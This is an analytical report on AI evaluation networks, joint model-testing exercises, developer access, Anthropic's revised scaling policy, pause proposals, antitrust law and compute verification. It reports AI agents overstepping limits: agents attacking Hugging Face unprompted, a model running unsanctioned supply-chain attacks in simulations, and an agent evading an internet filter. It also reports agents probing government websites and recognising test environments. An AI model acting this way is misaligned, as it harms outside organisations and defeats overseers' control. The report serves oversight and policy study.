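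In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, with the same ten members and Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American institute is part of the standards agency NIST, and NIST (2026) says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The narrower technical purpose probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

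### A pilot with three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes used familiar benchmarks to compare procedures and didn't expect to learn much about the model. One benchmark contained school arithmetic problems, and another asked questions about short texts, including some the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up.

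| Institute | Arithmetic, % correct | Reading, F1 score out of 100 | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning |

The institutes shared code and logs to find out why their arithmetic scores differed. Their software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, so about three-fifths of the errors it first recorded came from the test set-up.

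The reading scores, by contrast, differed because American staff had spent time improving their instructions, while the other two institutes had deliberately kept theirs simple. If a law had required a score of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the British and Singaporean ones. Both approaches are defensible, because simple instructions show roughly what a casual user gets, while polished ones come closer to what a skilled user could get. The latter matters more when the capability is dangerous.

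The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages and several ideas of harm

The second exercise, published in February 2025, covered Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. Some prompts sought help with crimes, privacy breaches, or copyright and patent infringement, and others were jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Institutes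 then marked the responses in languages they knew, such as Kiswahili for Kenya, and Cantonese and Farsi for Canada.

On average, the human markers found 85 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. They did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

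A third model marked the same responses, and its marks differed from the human markers' on 19 per cent of the Japanese responses and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often wrongly accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. For example, the tested model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The marking model accepted this response, but the human marker did not.

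Human markers also had to decide whose law and customs applied, because a request can be harmful in one member country and lawful in another. One prompt treated reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright, but the Canadian markers pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016.

Britain led a smaller strand on hacking, which tested Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 challenges and 13,000 French-designed prompts. This time the members agreed on the software and instructions at the start. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this made the review faster than in the pilot.

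### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, systems that use a model to take actions such as sending emails or transferring money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, each in nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website, or completed a harmless task safely. Singapore ran the main tests, France and Korea tried variations, and Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

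The larger of the two models passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller 23 per cent. These rates partly measure competence, because an agent that tried to do some of the harmless tasks and failed for technical reasons also failed the safety test. Incompetence could also make a model look safer than it was. Canadian reviewers saw agents start harmful tasks in Farsi and leave them half done because they couldn't work the tools. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their ability in the language improved.

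The institutes disagreed about what counted as safe. For example, if an agent sent a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, some annotators would call it a leak and others ordinary care. Canada's chapter reports that the larger model passed 57 per cent of the English tasks, while France's reports 60 per cent, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable cases differently. Marks given by two AI models differed from human marks on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and differed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

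In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 challenges, changing one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the AI Office took part. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any other variable. Doubling the amount of text a model could use brought almost no improvement. More random output hurt one model's performance, but the report identifies that model as Model E in the detailed results and Model F in the closing advice.

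The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the hacking strand used American code. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the network in November 2026 for *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found no later joint exercise. They also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models, while Kenya and Canada had no documented part in running any. The records don't show whether the two countries chose that role.

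An institute that only translates prompts and marks responses can't repeat a test when it doubts the result. Lack of compute is not always the obstacle. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that Adan and colleagues rate as highly independent, used only about 20 GPU-hours for a study of speech recognition in two African languages. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and lead part of the work.

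### Why a common method is easier than access

Two institutes choosing a test method face something close to an assurance game. If both adopt the shared method, they can compare results and each can skip some tests. An institute that adopts it alone has to rewrite its software without getting these benefits. One that keeps its own method while the other switches saves some work but loses the comparison, which is usually worth more than the work saved, so neither has much to gain by cheating.

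The institutes can still disagree over which testing method to share. Singapore built one of the network's two testing platforms, Moonshot, and Britain built the other, Inspect. Each would save effort if everyone used its own. Such disagreements delay the adoption of a standard but seldom end one already in use, because an institute that leaves can no longer compare its results with the others'.

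The network finished its first guidance in July 2026, twenty months after the pilot. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds on an American document and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep records. Canada's institute added a paper on what evaluators should publish. The paper favours being open about methods but withholding dangerous material and some test questions, partly because the questions might end up in developers' training data and inflate later scores.

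A developer deciding whether to submit its newest model for testing has more to lose. Suppose it needs 20 days for its own final checks and would earn $3 million a day after release. If the institute finishes within those 20 days, giving it access costs the developer almost nothing. If the institute needs 35 days, the developer loses $45 million, and perhaps its lead if a rival releases first. If two rivals both wait, they keep their relative positions, but each does better by releasing while the other waits. This is a prisoner's dilemma unless customers or governments punish a developer that skips the test.

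A developer will agree fairly readily to tests that fit its timetable, especially if the testers have expertise it lacks. It will be much less willing to promise to wait for the results, or to give access that might lead to a damaging report or a leak.

### Access on the developer's terms

At Bletchley in 2023, several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute this access. The American institute secured access that August, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements covering major models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. UK AISI now advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits.

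The institutes' access to models has remained patchy. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing it. An institute can download open models itself, as the American institute did with those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but only once they are available to everyone else too.

The form of access matters as much as its timing. Adan and colleagues point out that sending prompts and reading the replies is not enough to test many safety properties. Evaluators may need to see the model's internal workings or test it without its safeguards. They also need enough time and the freedom to choose their methods and publish their findings. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, said that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5. Readers can't tell from the report alone whether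 that staff removed anything.

Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. On 28 September 2026 UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web put the rate at 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. The institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without the company's help. The report came out more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model. The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also came out after release. Early results may have helped the developers, but the public could not use them to judge in advance whether release was wise.

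An institute can repeat some tests once a model is public to check whether the developer originally submitted a weakened version. It would have to keep its settings identical, because the pilot's scores on one benchmark varied by nine points even though the model had not changed. An honest developer may also have changed the model between tests, so a difference in scores would justify questions but would not prove deceit.

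### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators as part of a wider argument for slowing AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period and could see models still in training or used only by staff, whereas an institute usually gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks. The company would find it harder to choose a convenient time for the test. If evaluators at both companies could report publicly, each company would learn fairly soon whether the other was keeping its word.

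Evaluators who depend on a company for access have reason to avoid displeasing it. Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators under any given arrangement can choose what to test, publish without permission and continue without the provider's goodwill. An evaluator whom the company selects, pays and can dismiss would fail at least part of that test, even if it could examine the models closely. A shared fund could pay the evaluators and a panel of institutes could appoint them, but the company would still control the building and the computers.

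The pledges should be judged by what evaluators are allowed to see and whether they keep their access after an unfavourable report. A company that removed an evaluator would attract attention, so a promise of continued access is easier to monitor than a vague commitment to "work with" outside experts.

### When a test reaches outsiders

In 2026, misconfigured tests, including one that UK AISI disclosed, reached real people and organisations. A shared facility would make it harder to decide who should pay for such an accident.

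Suppose one institute writes a hacking task, another runs it at a facility in a third country, and the developer's model breaks into a hospital's network during the test. The hospital can try to sue whoever was careless, but each party can blame another, and government institutes may claim immunity in foreign courts. The third joint exercise divided the work like this, with Singapore running tasks that Kenya had written. Its tools were simulated, so they could not have caused such harm.

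The simplest rule would make whoever controls the facility's internet connection pay first, since that party can prevent most escapes at the lowest cost. It could then recover money from a developer that had misdescribed its model or an institute that had written a faulty task. But few countries would volunteer to host the facility if one accident could cost more than its annual budget, so the members would probably need shared insurance or a common fund. A non-binding forum could draft the contract, but the institutes and developers would have to sign it, and it could not limit the rights of anyone who had not signed, such as a hospital.

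Security is a second difficulty. A facility holding unreleased models from several companies would be a more attractive target for thieves than any one of them. If the models stay on the developers' own computers, there is less to steal from the facility, but the developers can see the test questions and stop a test they dislike. Cutting the facility off from the internet would protect outsiders but make the tests less realistic. In at least seven English-language runs of the third joint exercise, an agent appeared to recognise that its surroundings were simulated. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

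Members could reserve full isolation for the most dangerous tests and use simpler simulations for the rest. Either way, someone at the facility needs the authority to stop a test immediately, even if staff at the institute that designed it are off duty in another time zone.

### Legal powers of access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its right to evaluate general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the EU's filing duties.

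For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that fine would be $600 million, more than thirteen times the cost of the 15-day delay in the earlier example. The threat is also more credible than it is for a false entry in a register, because the Commission knows at once when a company has refused access. The Commission would still have to show that its request was proper, and it might settle for a much smaller fine.

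Illinois will instead require audits from 2028. Audits generally examine a company's records and procedures, so they can show whether it ran the tests it promised, which a test of the finished model can't. But a company can pass an audit by faithfully following a poor procedure. Testing and auditing would work best together, with the auditor checking that the institute received the model the company intended to release.

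The argument for mandatory testing is strongest for companies that would otherwise not take part. A voluntary institute depends on each developer's willingness to cooperate and on relations with its own government, and a developer with something to hide is the most likely to decline. Google's late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro broke no law. Requiring all developers to submit their models would also help those that already do, since their rivals could no longer gain time by refusing.

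Defenders of the voluntary institutes reply that the institutes see models earlier and learn more from companies. The EU's duties mainly apply once a provider puts a model on the European market, while the British and American institutes have tested models and safeguards before release. Anthropic let both institutes try several versions of the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests. OpenAI said in 2025 that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. A company might be less willing to show unfinished work to an agency that could fine it for any problems found.

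These examples show that cooperation can be valuable, but they involve companies that had agreed to it, so they provide little evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave. This supports starting with voluntary testing and keeping a legal right to test as a backstop. A developer that expects a compulsory evaluation after release has a good reason to let a friendly institute find the problems first.

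The EU's AI Office would find it hard to be both a member of the network and the enforcer of the AI Act. A developer that speaks freely to the British institute may hesitate if the results will go to every member, including the AI Office. The Commission could separate its testing staff from its enforcement staff, or the network could agree that members share methods and let each developer decide who sees its confidential results. The second option would let developers speak freely, but the other institutes would have to trust findings they could not check.

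## Company pledges to limit or pause frontier AI training

A developer that stops training may lose its lead, whereas submitting its newest model for testing delays it by a few weeks at most. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, signed by tens of thousands of people, asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. No company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was plainly because none could be confident that the others would follow.

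### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, none of which limited training. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The commitments took effect immediately and were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

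Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point wherever a company's own documents showed it had done what it had promised. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for that commitment and its results section gives 22.9, but the company scores it describes average out to the lower figure.

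A company may have scored zero only because it did not disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and publishing detailed security measures would help thieves. Some points were also easy to earn. Labelling had the highest average score, 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them.

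It is hard to tell from the scores whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. As with the routing norms, the companies that already took the subject seriously probably joined first.

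Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This was a promise to limit the use of compute, although each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite them later.

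Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with a framework in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. xAI met the deadline with a draft but did not finish it until August 2025. Anthropic argued around the time of the Paris summit that governments needed to enforce the transparency of these plans. The number of frameworks doesn't show whether a company would stop at its own threshold. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which wrote the first framework.

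### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the AI Seoul Summit. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind capabilities.

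Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was passing the same threshold, or about to, without equivalent protection. The wider exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that many people took the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

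Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
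- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Delaying uses up a lead, so a company three months ahead would have to delay for about three months at most. The policy requires no delay if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, though it could have done so without the clarification.

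Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. According to Williams and Freund, another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

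Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's change to its policy. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund thought that a public pledge had made it embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They also worried that companies that had copied the old policy would copy the weaker one too, and thought that a company so concerned about collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

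They came to accept the new version, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred candour to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic had also kept its existing safeguards and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months. This is a fair defence of the company, but it also gives others less reason to rely on unilateral pledges. Anthropic said that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before keeping it had required any sacrifice.

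### What the policy implies about the game

In June 2026 Anthropic's policy research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). This commitment, the company's second, fits an assurance game, in which a developer holds back if the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which it keeps training whatever the others do.

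Suppose two developers adopt Anthropic's policy and neither has a lead. The first commitment then binds neither of them. If both have strong safeguards and can see that the other does, both must keep them, even if that means delay. If neither has strong safeguards, neither has to wait. But if one adopts them first and can prove it, the other must adopt them too. A forum's hardest task would then be to find a developer willing to adopt them first.

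Developers fear pausing first because a careless rival may take the lead. In the earlier assurance game, pausing alone was worth 0, and a developer had to be only a little over 50 per cent sure that the other would pause. Suppose pausing alone is worth −9 instead, because the careless rival wins. If p is the developer's confidence that the other will pause, then 3p − 9(1 − p) must exceed 2p + (1 − p), so p must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Two companies could sincerely prefer a joint pause and still race because each was only 80 per cent sure that the other would pause.

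It is hard to know whether companies that pledge to pause if others do would prefer a joint pause. By Aumann's argument, a promise to cooperate proves little, and a conditional pledge requires nothing of a company until all the others act. A company would give stronger evidence of its preference by holding back when it could have gone ahead.

### The July letter and the September proposal

In July 2026, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports over 1,000 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow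 down yet, and as employees they could not commit their companies.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He argued this because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Even in 2026, he wanted slower progress without a halt to training.

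His plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to whatever others did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and its allies would seek to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

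Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model is a much weaker restraint than slowing research, because the developer keeps training and can use the unreleased model to build the next one.

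Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The exchange among the companies led OpenAI to match the promise on evaluators, but it produced no promise to train less.

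### Pauses that asked nothing of rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each independently stopped some work. OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| | What stopped | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
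| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached outside organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training had got past an internet filter |
| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

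The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the internet filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

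None of these pauses was conditional on what a rival did. An agent that breaks out of its test environment can harm the company that built it through lawsuits, lost customers and official investigations, so the company has reason to stop until it has fixed the fault. If the harm to itself was large enough, it would stop even in a prisoner's dilemma. A pause made in exchange for restraint by others would instead continue after the company had fixed the fault, and would end if another party resumed training. No developer has yet made such an exchange.

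Anthropic's delay of a training run comes closest to a sacrifice. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January because it wanted a higher safety standard first. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

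Felstead cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a rival that started level and kept going could handle tasks about 27 per cent longer after six weeks, and 2.8 times as long after six months. Anthropic probably lost less ground than this, because it continued smaller research projects. Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement, and the company's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 16 per cent that day. A fuller account, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that slower development suits the developers because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last.

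OpenAI did not announce a matching delay, but hours after Amodei's statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before moving up a level. Altman and Brockman did not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited their own recent pauses when calling for tighter rules.

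### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and press accounts mention no limit on training. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

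The accord could still be useful for pacing, because companies can't trust each other's restraint unless outsiders can look inside them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. However, that work follows from Anthropic's promise of 12 September, so not much of it can be credited to the accord.

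The dialogue that the United States and China announced four days before the accord commits them to even less. Besides the channel for reporting incidents, they agreed only to hold a further exchange by November. The channel could prevent one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It is easy to agree on because neither side gains from such a mistake and neither has to train less. Amodei wants to build on the dialogue while keeping controls on chip exports to China, but those controls will make it harder to convince Beijing that a slowdown isn't aimed at China.

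### Competition law

AI companies might break competition law if they agree with rivals to slow down, though not if each decides to do so on its own. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) also lists dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive information among the legal risks of cooperation.

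Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the risks are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

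The legal risk depends on how the pause works. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Companies could pause voluntarily, sign an agreement, or each contract with the same auditor, or a law could require them to pause. According to Felstead, voluntary pausing raises little legal concern and a formal agreement raises a lot. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective are also the best evidence in court that the companies had an agreement.

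Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days after Amodei's September essay and want to represent all other subscribers. They claim that the July letter and the executives' public replies to Amodei amounted to an agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The conspiracy claim seems weak because the replies contained no agreed limit, but the suit gives every developer a reason to say less in public about its rivals' pace.

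Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered developers a meeting if they had concerns and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. By analogy, developers could probably warn each other about a new jailbreak or an agent's escape method. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't settle whether they may discuss the pace of development or the timing of releases.

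The officials' suspicion is reasonable. If Albergotti is right that slower development would help developers' finances, developers would find it easier to keep to a joint slowdown, but they would also have a motive unrelated to safety for agreeing to one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, also has a financial motive, since fewer new models would mean fewer chip orders.

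Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on when courts should weigh the benefits of a pausing agreement instead of condemning it automatically. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. A multistakeholder forum has no authority to do any of this. If it hosted a negotiation over training limits, the companies would face much the same legal risk as if they met privately. Work on how to measure training or report incidents would carry less risk.

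A law requiring developers to slow down would largely remove the problem, because companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. Amodei made this his main proposal in November. His principles include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on using AI to improve AI. A company could not use a new model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. If the model were markedly stronger, the company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend that period. To slow the frontier itself, he would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. He prefers this to a cap on the computing power that companies use to improve AI.

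Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Amodei replies that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the regulator to set that threshold.

### What a verifier would have to measure

Felstead quotes Anthropic's requirements for a credible pause. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compares this to an extremely complex form of arms control.

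Counting chips would be much easier than finding out what they are used for. Suppose a developer has a million H100s and says they are all serving customers. If it secretly uses a tenth of them for training, at 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. An inspector who could estimate the number of chips serving customers only to within 10 per cent would miss the run, even though it would reach New York's and California's thresholds for a frontier model.

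Training and serving customers use chips differently. When a developer trains a large model from scratch, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas small groups of chips can answer customers' questions separately. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers because the model spends much of its time generating answers in both cases. A verifier would therefore need the developer's records of which jobs ran on which chips, and some way to confirm that the records were complete.

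The parties would also have to decide whether the pause covers small experiments. A developer allowed to run them can keep finding more efficient methods during the pause and then advance quickly when it ends. Banning them would also stop much safety research, which uses the same small models. Anthropic let its smaller projects continue during its own delay. That was reasonable for a pause it had chosen itself, but a rival that had paused in return would probably have complained.

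Counting chips can't show whether a company is obeying limits on how it uses its finished models. To enforce Amodei's 14-day rule, someone would have to see what staff and agents were asking a new model to do. Embedded evaluators could read the logs of those requests, but they would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and much work contributes to both.

OpenAI's ceiling would require a common measure of intelligence. The company has suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that developers calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A verifier would have to test every model on the same hidden texts, using the same method. Even then, perplexity would not show what a model could do with tools or as part of a swarm.

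Checks would also have to be frequent. The hidden run in the example takes 29 days, so quarterly reports might not reveal it until two months after it had finished. By then the developer would have the model, and the others could not take it away.

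## How far the internet record applies to AI compute

A developer can finish a secret training run before its rivals notice, so a promise to pause training needs more than goodwill to back it. Some people are encouraged by the internet, where competing companies have cooperated for decades though few laws require it.

1. Internet bodies have coordinated rivals without binding authority.
2. AI compute resembles the internet in the ways that made this possible.
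3. Similar forums can therefore coordinate AI compute.

The first premise is only partly true. Members of MANRS did best on measures that also protected them, and the bodies that allocate names and addresses write their rules into contracts. Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican academic and former ICANN board member, recalled at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum that domain-name companies agreed to work with other groups because they feared strong competition rules from the US government (transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025)).

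### Defenders and sceptics

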